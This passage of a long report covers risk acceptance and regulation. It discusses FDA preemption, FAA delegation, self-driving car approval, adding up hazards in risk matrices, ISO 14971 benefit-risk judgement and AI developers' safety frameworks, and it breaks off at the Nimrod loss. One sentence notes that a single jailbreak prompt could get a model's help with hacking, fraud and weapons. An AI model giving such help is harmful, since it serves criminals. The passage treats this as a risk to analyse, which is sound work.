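FDA approval can protect the manufacturer in court. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against a patient who was injured when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. Because the FDA had approved the catheter, he couldn't bring state-law claims that would have required it to be safer than the FDA demanded. Medtronic still had duties to the FDA, but the approval removed part of its liability to patients. Federal car safety law, in contrast, specifically provides that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law. Anyone who relies on an approval should check whether it limits the right to sue.

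### Delegation and independent assessors

In the United States, the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Under its main scheme for companies, a unit of the manufacturer's own employees decides on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design comply with regulations. The FAA supervises the unit and makes some decisions itself.

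The employees know the aircraft well, but an engineer in the unit who finds a fault may delay a product whose sales help pay her salary. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing's employees had helped to certify, Congress required the FAA to approve new members of these units individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. The FAA can also take tasks back. In 2022 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 787s, and in September 2025 it let the company issue them again in alternate weeks.

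EU rules require a railway or supplier planning a significant change, such as a new signalling system, to have an independent body check how it identified hazards and controlled the risks. The body must be accredited or officially recognised. It writes a report, but the company decides what to do about the conclusions. The company must justify in writing any conclusion it rejects, and then declare that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

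An FAA delegate can make a finding with the government's authority, while a European rail assessor only gives an opinion. The assessor's report still makes a problem harder for the company to ignore, because anyone investigating an accident can read it alongside the company's reasons for disagreeing. However, the company usually pays the assessor and decides whether a change is significant enough to need one.

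### Self-driving cars in Britain and America

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it legally counts as self-driving. To be authorised, the car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

A company must take responsibility for each authorised car and make sure it continues to pass this test. A person sitting in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Authorisation therefore moves some responsibility from the driver to the company, not to the government that approved the car. If the company fails in its duties, the government can fine it or suspend the authorisation.

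In June 2025 the UK government said it would put the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027 and allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under separate permits. On that timetable, no company can have a full authorisation as of October 2026.

The US federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for things like brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards measures how well software drives, so a company can add a self-driving system to an ordinary car without federal approval. If it removes the steering wheel and pedals, it may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers, and an exemption usually covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of certain crashes involving automated cars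 and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

States can add their own approvals. California requires companies to get permits before they test or operate driverless cars on its roads. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software.

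A recall came too late for the woman, though it may have protected others. Advance approval wouldn't necessarily have caught the fault either, because the assessors would have had to think of that sequence of events. They also couldn't have confirmed the car's fatal accident rate. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule for clean tests, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its cars do at least as well. An authority that approves cars sooner has to rely on simulations, track tests and less serious crashes.

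### Who knows the risk and who gains from it

The best argument for leaving the decision with the operator is that it knows the installation better than any regulator. Inspectors visit occasionally and depend on the operator for most of their information. Wilkinson warned that a safety case can make a badly run installation look better than it is, and that regulators therefore need to check on site.

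But the operator may not use its knowledge until somebody requires it to. Wilkinson described a 1970s oil platform whose owner had later connected an extra pipeline. The operator could have looked for problems earlier, but it realised only while preparing the safety case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves. It spent about £6 million on modifications. HSE thought that safety might improve as much because operators knew it would examine their cases as because of the examination itself.

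The operator also gains from going ahead, while some of the people at risk gain nothing. A regulator doesn't profit from the oil, and it answers to the public through ministers and Parliament. HSE (2025) guidance for inspectors links public trust to whether inspectors make sure companies have taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

A regulator's independence can weaken over time. Its specialists may have come from the industry or hope to work there, and after years of meetings they may start to see problems as the company does. This is known as *regulatory capture*. Delegating technical work adds to the danger, because a regulator that stops doing the work may lose the people who could question how others do it.

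Regulators can also be too cautious. An official who permits a reactor that later leaks will face an inquiry, but few people will blame her for one that opens three years late. The Fingleton review made this complaint about Britain's nuclear sector, and according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the government has promised a "reset". The reset could correct a real bias or make inspectors reluctant to refuse anything, and faster approvals alone wouldn't show which had happened.

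A company may also stop thinking hard about a risk once it expects a regulator to check it. ONR warns its inspectors that if they get involved too early or too often, licensees may wrongly assume that ONR has accepted their draft proposals. It therefore expects a licensee's final internal committee to approve a safety case before the licensee submits it. Inspectors may sometimes read a mature draft, but they shouldn't give formal feedback on it.

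This order makes sense for other industries too. The organisation first decides whether it would accept the risk and records who made that decision, and then the regulator decides whether to allow it. If the regulator goes first, the organisation may treat permission as proof that the risk is acceptable.

A regulator's extra approval is most valuable where one accident could kill many people who had no say in accepting the risk, and where nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. A recall can work for a car whose faults show up in minor crashes and whose maker can update the software overnight, but not for a reactor that has already melted down.

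### Studies of the different regimes

There is little evidence on which arrangement prevents more harm. In its 1995 evaluation, HSE compared the risk before and after planned improvements at 13 offshore installations whose safety cases gave enough figures. The total expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall.

The operators and their contractors calculated these numbers, and some of the improvements weren't finished, so the numbers don't show how many people actually died. There was also no comparison group. Operators had other reasons to improve their platforms after Piper Alpha, and HSE said it couldn't separate the effects. When researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten said the main influence was the Cullen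 report. Complying with the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because companies often sell the same device in Europe and the United States. In a 2016 study in the *BMJ*, Hwang and colleagues followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, against 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

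At the time, the FDA generally demanded more clinical evidence for high-risk devices than European notified bodies did, so the result is consistent with stricter approval keeping out some bad devices. But companies chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their less proven devices to Europe. The EU has since tightened its rules.

The study compares two systems of prior approval, so it can't show whether either is safer than self-certification. Self-driving cars might eventually provide that comparison, but only if the same models operate in Britain and America, both countries count crashes the same way, and researchers can allow for the different roads.

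## Can many acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one?

Officials usually accept risks one hazard at a time, but the people who use a system face all of its hazards together. They can be in serious danger even if every entry in the hazard log looks acceptable.

### Two hundred Medium risks

Suppose the US Army is buying a vehicle with 200 independent hazards, each of which could kill somebody. The engineers estimate the probability of each at just under one in a million over the vehicle's life. By the Department of Defense's example figures, each hazard is Improbable and its risk Medium, so the programme manager can accept it. (At exactly one in a million, it would be Remote and the risk Serious.)

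If p is the probability for one hazard, the chance that at least one of the 200 causes a fatal accident is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ ≈ 200p

That comes to just under 2 in 10,000, or about one vehicle in 5,000. A single hazard with that probability would be a Serious risk, and a Program Executive Officer would have to accept it with the users' agreement. Here the programme manager can accept the same total risk through 200 separate decisions.

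If the Army buys 5,000 of these vehicles, it should expect about one fatal accident. The department describes Improbable for a fleet as "unlikely to occur, but possible". That description fits each hazard, which has about one chance in 200 of killing anybody in the fleet, but not all 200 hazards together.

Clemens notes in *Professional Safety* that the hazards on such lists tend to be independent, so the sum of their risks approximates the total risk of the system. The eight steps of MIL-STD-882E don't include adding these risks together.

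The true total may be far below 2 in 10,000, because the Improbable category has no lower limit. If each hazard had a probability of one in a billion, the total would be 2 in 10 million. Both cases would look the same in a log that records only the letter E.

The department also wrote its bands for single hazards. A complex vehicle's total risk will nearly always be well above the risk from a typical single hazard, and whoever set the signing levels may have allowed for that. If so, the total needs its own limit.

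### Splitting one hazard into ten

A programme can also lower its risk ratings by splitting one hazard into several in the log. Suppose a hazard has a probability of 5 in a million, which makes the risk Serious. If an engineer lists its ten equally likely causes as separate hazards, each has a probability of 5 in ten million and is rated Medium, although the vehicle is unchanged.

| What the log lists | Rating of each line | Total probability | Who may accept each line |
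|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hazards, each just under 1 in a million | Medium | Just under 1 in 5,000 | Programme manager |
| One hazard at 5 in a million | Serious | 1 in 200,000 | Program Executive Officer, if the user representative concurs |
| The same hazard as ten causes, each 5 in ten million | Medium | 1 in 200,000 | Programme manager |

The programme manager can accept the first total but not the second, which is 40 times smaller.

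This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose software errors cause 15% of the infusion pump's runaways and lost sensor signals cause the rest. The new drive helps only with lost signals, so software errors would kill a patient in about 0.75 of every million pump lifetimes, and lost signals in about 0.43. The combined risk is about 1.2 per million, which is rated Serious. If the software and electronics teams each keep their own entry, both entries are rated Medium.

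Strictly, both causes belong under one hazard, but "the controller commands the wrong speed" could also be considered a separate hazard. Engineers can list causes separately so that each has its own control and owner, then combine the probabilities of all the causes that lead to the same accident before anyone decides who must sign.

Analysts conventionally rate each entry only by the hazard's worst credible outcome, and Clemens warns that this can also understate the risk. For example, a hazard that kills somebody in one of two million system lives would be rated Medium, even if it also causes a permanent partial disability in one of 500, which would be rated Serious.

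### Where dependence matters

If the probability for each hazard is right, the expected number of accidents is the sum of those probabilities, even if the hazards are related. Dependence between hazards then only makes accidents cluster, so more systems have none and a few have several. Dependence is a bigger problem when engineers ignore it while estimating the probabilities.

If the pump's flow monitor and new drive fail independently, both should fail in one runaway in 10,000. But if a fault in a shared power supply disables both in one runaway in 1,000, the estimate rises from one death in two million pump lives to at least one in 200,000, which is rated Serious. The estimate for any other entry that relies on the same power supply may be too low for the same reason, and the total would include all of these errors.

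Some combinations of failures don't appear in the list at all. Pilots might cope with weak brakes, or with the failure of a thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, but not with both on a short, wet runway. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an early circular on aircraft system failures, told manufacturers to consider faults in separate systems if losing both functions at once would be dangerous. European rules also require designers to consider systems in relation to each other. Sassofia (2024), a training company, explains that no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and that designers should take special care to stop one event from damaging several backup channels.

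A control that reduces the risk from many hazards can look too expensive if each log entry is judged alone. The warehouse company refused £50,000 of automatic braking because, with a gate fitted, it was worth only £1,500 at the crossing. But the trucks would brake everywhere. If they use four similar crossings, the braking is worth £6,000 and costs about eight times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to buy it, even though it would refuse it at each crossing judged separately.

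### Why risk ratings cannot be added

Engineers need probabilities to calculate total risk, but many hazard logs contain only ratings. No fixed number of Medium risks equals a Serious one, because Medium under 882E covers both a death with a probability below one in a million and a trivial injury that happens on one system in ten.

Numbering the cells of the matrix doesn't help, because the numbers only rank the risks. On a scale where 1 is worst, two risks ranked 4 would add up to 8, a milder rank than either of them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with matrices. According to Rodriguez, 882E replaced risk values from 1 to 20 with codes such as 3D.

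The best-known criticism of risk matrices is a 2008 paper by Cox, which Talbot summarises in a blog post. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

The 882E matrix can rank a risk with a small expected loss above one with a much larger expected loss. A $10 million loss with a probability of one in a million is Serious, though the expected loss is only $10. A $9 million loss with a probability of 9 in 10,000 is Medium, though the expected loss is $8,100. The programme manager could accept the second risk but not the first.

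Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when severe accidents tend to be rare and minor ones common, a pattern many systems follow.

People also introduce errors when they use risk matrices. JPT, a petroleum industry journal, published a review of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice. The known flaws it lists include inconsistent decisions about which risks to accept and "centering bias", a tendency to choose the middle of a scale. The reviewers thought some flaws could be corrected but others were harder to fix.

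The main argument for matrices is that a team can use them to sort 400 hazards in a few days, including hazards with no failure data. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative numerical data but considers verbal descriptions appropriate where such data don't exist. Comparing random pairs of hazards is also a harsh test of a matrix, since a team mostly needs to separate the deadly hazards from the trivial ones.

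Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. But people still have to supply the numbers, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. A matrix is probably good enough for deciding which hazard to work on first. To judge the total risk, engineers also need to keep a record in the log of the estimate behind each rating and its range of uncertainty.

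### Starting with a total and dividing it

Aviation regulators started by limiting the total risk from system failures. Historically, large aeroplanes had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. In *AMJ25.1309*, older guidance for certifying aeroplanes, European regulators therefore asked that all system failures together cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours in a new design.

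Nobody could check that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely. They gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is the origin of the limit of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. The limit lets flight-control engineers check their own figure without waiting for the engine team.

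However, the total is correct only if the assumed number of failure conditions is correct. An aeroplane with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended risk. European regulators now also apply the figure to some vertical take-off aircraft, which may have a very different number of failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness argues for revisiting the assumptions.

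The Army could set a budget for its vehicle in the same way. It might allow one fatal accident in 10,000 vehicle lives, divide that among the known hazards, and hold some back for hazards that engineers find later. If a hazard's causes have to share its allowance, splitting the hazard into ten lines doesn't increase the allowance, whereas a fixed limit for each line would multiply it by ten.

### Risk to one person and deaths in one accident

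A total for the whole system doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose a warehouse has 30 hazards, each with one chance in 20,000 a year of killing a worker. If each one threatens a different worker, everybody's risk is well below HSE's upper limit of one in 1,000 for workers. If all 30 threaten the same maintenance technician, her risk is about one in 670, which is unacceptable. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases. To find people like her, the company has to add up the risks each person faces, allowing for how long they are exposed to each hazard.

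An average death rate also doesn't show how many people could die at once. A machine that kills one person every 100 years and a plant that kills 100 people every 10,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year. Engineers can show the difference with an *F–N curve*, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people. The 882E matrix can't show it because one death and a thousand deaths both fall in its Catastrophic severity category.

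Engineers using the curve also have to add up the probabilities of different accidents. Suppose a chemical plant could have an explosion that kills 60 people or a gas leak that kills 80, each with a probability of one in 8,000 a year. HSE's proposed limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people is one in 5,000 a year. Each accident's probability is below the limit, but their combined probability is one in 4,000 a year, so the plant exceeds it.

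### Accepting the total as a separate decision

Someone must still decide whether the total is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence's risk acceptance procedure requires managers to review each risk and the system's combined risk before the project finalises its safety case report for a major milestone. They must ask whether the team has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risks "individually and in total". ISO 14971 also requires medical device manufacturers to judge the overall residual risk.

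The ministry's procedure is weaker on records. It mainly requires management to endorse the evidence for each accident in the log, so a project could obtain every endorsement without recording a decision about the total risk. It would be better to have a separate entry that lists the total risk, the main shared causes, the people most exposed and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

The ministry also tells safety committees to resist increasingly complex calculations whose added time and cost they can't justify. A rough sum is usually enough to show whether the total risk is close to a limit. If the total is close, the committee has a reason to pay for a more careful estimate.

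### How AI developers combine risks

The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks tend to cover accepting individual risks, but that methods for combining those risks and criteria for accepting the combined risk are "often absent or left implicit".

One reason is that the harms are so different. The same model might help criminals steal money, help somebody build a chemical weapon, erode public trust and violate people's privacy. A developer could weight each risk and add up the results, which the review describes as a relatively simple method. But the developer would have to decide how many privacy violations are as bad as one death, and the total might depend more on that choice than on any test of the model.

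Another established approach, called "globally at least equivalent", allows an organisation to accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer might then accept a higher risk of chemical attacks because it had reduced fraud, though the people an attack could kill may gain little from that reduction.

The review leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It probably should, since a limit on a single risk has little effect if good results elsewhere can offset a breach. A limit on total risk would then be an additional test, which a model could fail even if each of its risks were acceptable on its own.

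Developers could make some progress without a common scale. For example, they could add up the expected deaths from every kind of misuse and assess privacy harms separately. They could also examine safeguards that protect against several hazards. If one prompt gets past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, it may get the model to help with hacking, fraud and weapons.

Risk can also build up from one model to the next. Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the increase over a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk of the one before, the tenth has about 63% more risk than the original baseline. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic. A developer that also compared each release with a fixed baseline would see the total increase.

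## How is overall residual risk weighed against benefit for medical devices?

Medical device makers weigh the total remaining risk against what the device does for patients, because the patient who runs the risk usually also gets the benefit. A total risk that would rule out a forklift truck may therefore be acceptable in a medical device. For example, someone who will probably die of heart failure may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in 100. Makers usually follow ISO 14971, which regulators in many countries recognise.

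### The steps of ISO 14971

The current edition of ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any acceptable level. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) describes how manufacturers set these criteria. Van Vroonhoven works for Philips and leads the working group behind the standard. A company's top management first defines a policy for setting the criteria, based on the law where the company will sell, international standards, the state of the art and the concerns of people affected. The team developing a device then sets criteria that follow the policy and records them in its risk management plan.

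The criteria come first so that nobody can adjust them to suit a finished pump. Many companies use a risk matrix at this stage, but van Vroonhoven stresses that a matrix alone is not a set of criteria. For example, if a regulation sets a specific limit, the device must meet it wherever the risk falls on the matrix.

The team then estimates each risk. It can split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

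P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that somebody is exposed to the hazard, and P2 is the probability that the exposure harms them. Suppose one infusion pump in 200,000 gives a patient painkiller too fast at some point in its life, and one in ten of those patients dies. The probability of a death is then one in two million per pump. The team must also estimate the lesser harms to the other nine in ten patients.

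US defence engineers record a hazard's risk before and after controls. Van Vroonhoven discourages estimating the risk before a control if that control is always part of the design. For example, nobody will ever use a pump without its built-in flow monitor. Skipping the estimate saves work, but readers of the file then can't see how much of the pump's safety depends on the monitor.

If a risk fails the criteria, the team adds controls, verifies them and estimates the risk again. Sometimes it still fails. Suppose the company accepts at most one death in 100,000 patients from the painkiller stopping their breathing when given at the prescribed rate, but the estimate with a breathing alarm is one in 50,000. If no further control is practicable, the company may do a *benefit-risk analysis*, in which it gathers clinical evidence on whether the pain relief outweighs this risk. If the relief doesn't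 outweigh the risk, the company has to change the pump, restrict its intended use (perhaps by excluding patients with sleep apnoea) or abandon it.

Once each individual risk has been accepted, the team judges the overall residual risk. Under the 2007 edition, the team first compared the total with the criteria and considered benefits only if the total failed. According to van Vroonhoven, this left it unclear which criteria applied and whether the first comparison could already include benefits. The 2019 edition requires a single judgement that always weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use. The plan must include the method and the criteria, and the criteria can differ from those for individual risks. A benefit means a good effect on a patient's health, on patient management or on public health, so the company's profit doesn't count.

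Before the company sells the device, it reviews whether the team carried out the plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. People with the appropriate authority sign the resulting report. Unlike American defence rules, the standard doesn't require more senior people to accept larger risks. Top management instead influences the decision through the policy, which it often sets years before it knows what the risks are.

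After release, the manufacturer must look for new information, including public information about similar products. It must act if it finds a new hazard, if a risk is no longer acceptable, if the benefits no longer outweigh the overall risk, or if the state of the art has changed.

ISO leaves it to doctors and patients, not the manufacturer, to decide whether a particular patient should have the device. The manufacturer must therefore disclose significant residual risks, such as reddened skin after radiotherapy.

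### How a team judges the whole device

A companion document, ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), gives guidance on making the overall judgement. Bills (2021), in *ISO 14971:2019*, notes that the document lists several approaches without recommending one over the others. Bills has served on the committee responsible for the standard for more than 20 years.

One approach is to plot all the device's risks on a single chart. The overall residual risk may be unacceptable if a large share of them fall in the middle band, where each risk was accepted only because nobody could reduce it further.

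The team can also compare the device with similar ones. If a rival pump has been on the market for ten years, its accident reports and recalls include causes that nobody put in a hazard log. This is useful because the company's sum of risks covers only the hazards its engineers thought of. But hospitals don't report every accident, so the rival may look safer than it is.

In the end, a group of experts has to make a judgement. Bills suggests including doctors with current experience of the device, its designers, specialists in product liability insurance, and risk experts from outside the project. The group should read the whole risk management file first.

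The group also needs to look for risks that interact. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of a single control that has to deal with two independent risks at once. Suppose the pump uses the same alarm for an empty drug bag and for air in the line. Each entry in the log looks fine, because the nurse will hear the alarm. But if nine alarms in ten mean an empty bag, she may finish what she is doing before checking the pump, which is dangerous when the cause is air. Harms can interact too. Drowsiness and a weak leg may each be minor, but a patient with both is more likely to fall.

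ISO doesn't prescribe a formula for weighing overall residual risk against benefit. Bills argues that nobody can calculate benefit as one number, because it consists of many independent factors. A team may have to compare less pain with better mobility, or relief this month with damage in ten years. The file therefore contains a written argument, with numbers where the evidence includes them.

A device's residual risk can also become unacceptable when a safer alternative appears, even if the device hasn't changed. Bills describes an early mechanical heart with a death rate of 40%. The manufacturer considered that risk unacceptable until it took into account that 70% of patients died without the device. The FDA eventually cleared it. Less than a year later, a competitor brought out a device with a death rate of 30%, and by Bills's account the first manufacturer had to withdraw its product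 until it could match the new standard. The first heart still resulted in 30 fewer deaths per 100 patients than no device, but 10 more than the competitor's.

### "As far as possible" in EU law

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can stop once a risk meets its criteria. The European Union's rule, to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", demands more. Manufacturers must also judge each hazard's residual risk and the overall residual risk acceptable. (Despite the word "ratio", nobody has to divide one number by another.)

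*ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a set of answers from the British standards body BSI, gives a stopping rule for risk control. The manufacturer keeps adding controls until another one would not reduce risk further or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. ISO's process allows for this rule because the company's policy has to take account of local law, and its criteria can include the rule.

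A cheap control for a rare accident shows the difference from ALARP. Suppose a second flow sensor costs £40 a pump and would halve the chance of a fatal overdose, which is one in two million. At £2 million a death, the benefit is 50p. The cost is 80 times that, so a British employer using a disproportion factor of ten could refuse the sensor. An EU manufacturer can't rely on that calculation, but it could refuse the sensor if the device often stopped the pump by mistake and left patients in pain.

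The state of the art limits the duty to reduce risks as far as possible, which, read literally, could require a fourth sensor and a fifth. Under the European Union's parallel law on diagnostic tests, manufacturers should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art in medicine when they reduce risks as far as possible. They can often find the stopping point in an international standard that describes a specific technical solution. If no standard calls for a second sensor and no rival fits one, a manufacturer has a reasonable case for not adding it. Cost probably still influences the limit, even if nobody mentions it, because a control that no company can afford is unlikely to become the state of the art.

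### What the FDA weighs

US law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how its reviewers do this for new types of device and for those that need the most demanding form of approval. They consider the type, size, likelihood and duration of the benefit to patients. They assess harms in a similar way, including the consequences of wrong results from diagnostic tests. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is and what other treatments exist.

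Whether a device is approved can depend on the alternatives. The FDA refused an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital, because implanting it took two days and similar monitors needed no implant. It approved a device for a rare, fatal cancer that seemed to work only as well as the standard treatment, because its side effects were milder.

The FDA also considers how much risk patients will accept. In one of its hypothetical cases, a permanent implant relieves a severe chronic condition in 75% of patients, but the surgery kills 1%. The manufacturer has data showing most patients would take that chance because other treatments have failed them. The FDA would probably approve the implant. The agency treats a risk as unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it for the probable benefit. It can therefore approve a device that many patients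 would refuse, as long as they are free to refuse it.

Considering patients' preferences when weighing a device's risks against its benefits respects those who are desperate for a treatment, but the evidence on preferences often comes from the manufacturer. People may answer differently depending on whether a survey describes a 1% chance of death or a 99% chance of survival. The FDA advises that preference studies cover patients' unwillingness to use a device as well as their willingness.

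### A screening aid that finds more cancers

Suppose a company makes software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In this invented example, a radiologist working alone finds 50 cancers among 10,000 women. With the software, she finds 58, but she also sends 240 more women without cancer for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue with a needle. Most of those women will have a few anxious days and a bruise, and a few will get an infection.

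Whether this is worth it depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. If that number is w, the net benefit, measured in biopsies, is

net benefit = extra cancers found × w − extra unnecessary biopsies

For the software, that is 8w − 240. The software does more good than harm if w is above 30.

Now suppose a clinic could have a second radiologist read every X-ray instead. She would find six extra cancers and cause 60 unnecessary biopsies.

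| One missed cancer is as bad as | Software, compared with one radiologist | Second radiologist, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unnecessary biopsies | −80 | 60 |
| 50 unnecessary biopsies | 160 | 240 |
| 100 unnecessary biopsies | 560 | 540 |

At a weight of 50, the software is worth having in a town with one radiologist, but a city hospital would do better to hire a second radiologist if it can. The software is the better choice there only if the weight is above 90. The right weight can't be determined from the company's trial, because it is a judgement about what matters to patients.

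The benefit may also be overestimated. Some cancers found by screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. If that is true of four of the eight extra cancers, four women have treatment they didn't need. If each needless treatment counts as 20 unnecessary biopsies, the total harm rises to the equivalent of 320 biopsies. Only four detections are useful, so the break-even weight rises from 30 to 80.

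The FDA works through a similar trade-off in the other direction, using a hypothetical blood test that helps doctors decide which women with a suspicious X-ray can put off a biopsy. In a study of 400 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the test would spare 225 healthy women an immediate biopsy and miss three cancers, or 75 biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. The manufacturer argues that only 1.3% of the women with a negative result have cancer, below the 2% that doctors already accept in a lower-risk group.

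The FDA isn't persuaded, because the figure of 75 gives a missed cancer the same weight as an avoided biopsy, and patients usually have little tolerance for a delayed diagnosis. The agency says it might find the test not approvable, but would probably ask an advisory panel first. The figure is also uncertain. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from one to about eight or nine missed cancers per 100, which puts the ratio between 225 and about 26.

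A woman who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 100 unnecessary biopsies should reject this blood test and welcome the screening software. One who puts it at 50 should accept both, if the alternative to the software is a single radiologist. (The comparison isn't exact, because doctors would see the women with negative blood tests again within months, and a cancer missed at screening may go unnoticed for longer.)

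Bills is right that such sums can't replace judgement, but a manufacturer could still report the break-even weight. Doctors and patients could then discuss whether a missed cancer is worse than 30 unnecessary biopsies, which is easier than discussing a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Devices that use machine learning

Software like this usually learns from examples, and it can learn the wrong thing. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), written jointly with the American medical-instrument association AAMI, describes a program trained to tell wolves from huskies that learned to recognise snow instead, because many of the wolf photos had snow in the background. A screening program might similarly learn to recognise some feature of the X-ray machines in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

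This can change the balance of benefit and risk from one hospital to another. If the software finds eight extra cancers per 10,000 women in the trial hospitals but only two in hospitals with older machines, and causes as many biopsies in both, the break-even weight is 30 in the trial hospitals and 120 in the others. An average over all the hospitals would hide this difference. It could also hide poor results for one group of women. BSI lists bias and health inequity among the risks of machine learning.

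BSI and AAMI's guide 34971 helps manufacturers apply the unchanged steps of ISO 14971 to systems that may learn from new data, act with less oversight from doctors and give results that doctors can't explain. The guide also warns that manufacturers may miss hazards or underestimate risks because they lack experience with similar technology. This lack of experience particularly weakens the judgement of overall residual risk, because comparison with similar devices is one of the few checks on what the engineers left out.

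In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asked manufacturers to report how well a device works for different groups of patients, and to consider the risk that users lack the information they need to interpret its results. The agency also allows manufacturers to agree some later software changes with it in advance.

ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, an international guide to machine learning in medical devices, in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the guide builds on the AAMI text and adds no new process. The guide doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. Makers of those devices can still follow ISO 14971, which covers software sold for a medical purpose, but they must work out for themselves how to estimate the risk from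 a program that can give a different answer each time.

### When benefit excuses a weak control

Weighing benefit against risk could seem to excuse a missing control, because severe pain is bad enough that almost any working pump does more good than harm compared with no pump. Suppose the company leaves out the flow monitor to save £30. About one pump in 2,000 would then kill somebody, instead of one in two million. The total benefit might still far exceed the total risk, because each pump treats many patients over its life.

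ISO's order of steps should prevent a manufacturer from using the pump's pain relief to justify leaving out a £30 monitor. Benefit may justify a single risk only after the manufacturer finds that further control isn't practicable, and adding the monitor clearly is practicable. EU law also requires the monitor, however much the pump helps patients. A benefit can justify a risk only if avoiding the risk would mean giving up some of the benefit, and patients get the same pain relief with or without the monitor.

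This works only if the manufacturer is honest about what is practicable. Bills describes benefit as an alternative way to release a product whose residual risk the company has judged unacceptable. He also says regulators felt that manufacturers considered benefit only as an afterthought, which is why the 2019 edition uses "benefit-risk" instead of "risk-benefit". Changing the word order won't stop a company from using benefit late in development to justify releasing a product. It would help more if reviewers asked for the list of rejected controls, with reasons, before reading about benefits.

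Competing devices provide another check on residual risk. If every rival pump has a flow monitor, a pump without one falls behind the state of the art. A new kind of device has no rivals for comparison, and the FDA may tolerate more uncertainty about a device that addresses an unmet medical need. That helps patients who have no other treatment, but it also means that weak risk controls are most likely to be accepted in the devices that people understand least.

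## How do hazards come to be closed too early or only on paper?

Anyone who accepts a residual risk relies on the hazard log being accurate. Official inquiries into the losses of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and two Space Shuttles found that people had recorded dangerous problems as settled although engineers had not fixed them or had barely examined them.

### Nimrod: a safety case signed off unfinished

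On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, new evidence pointed to an overflow as the source of the fuel.

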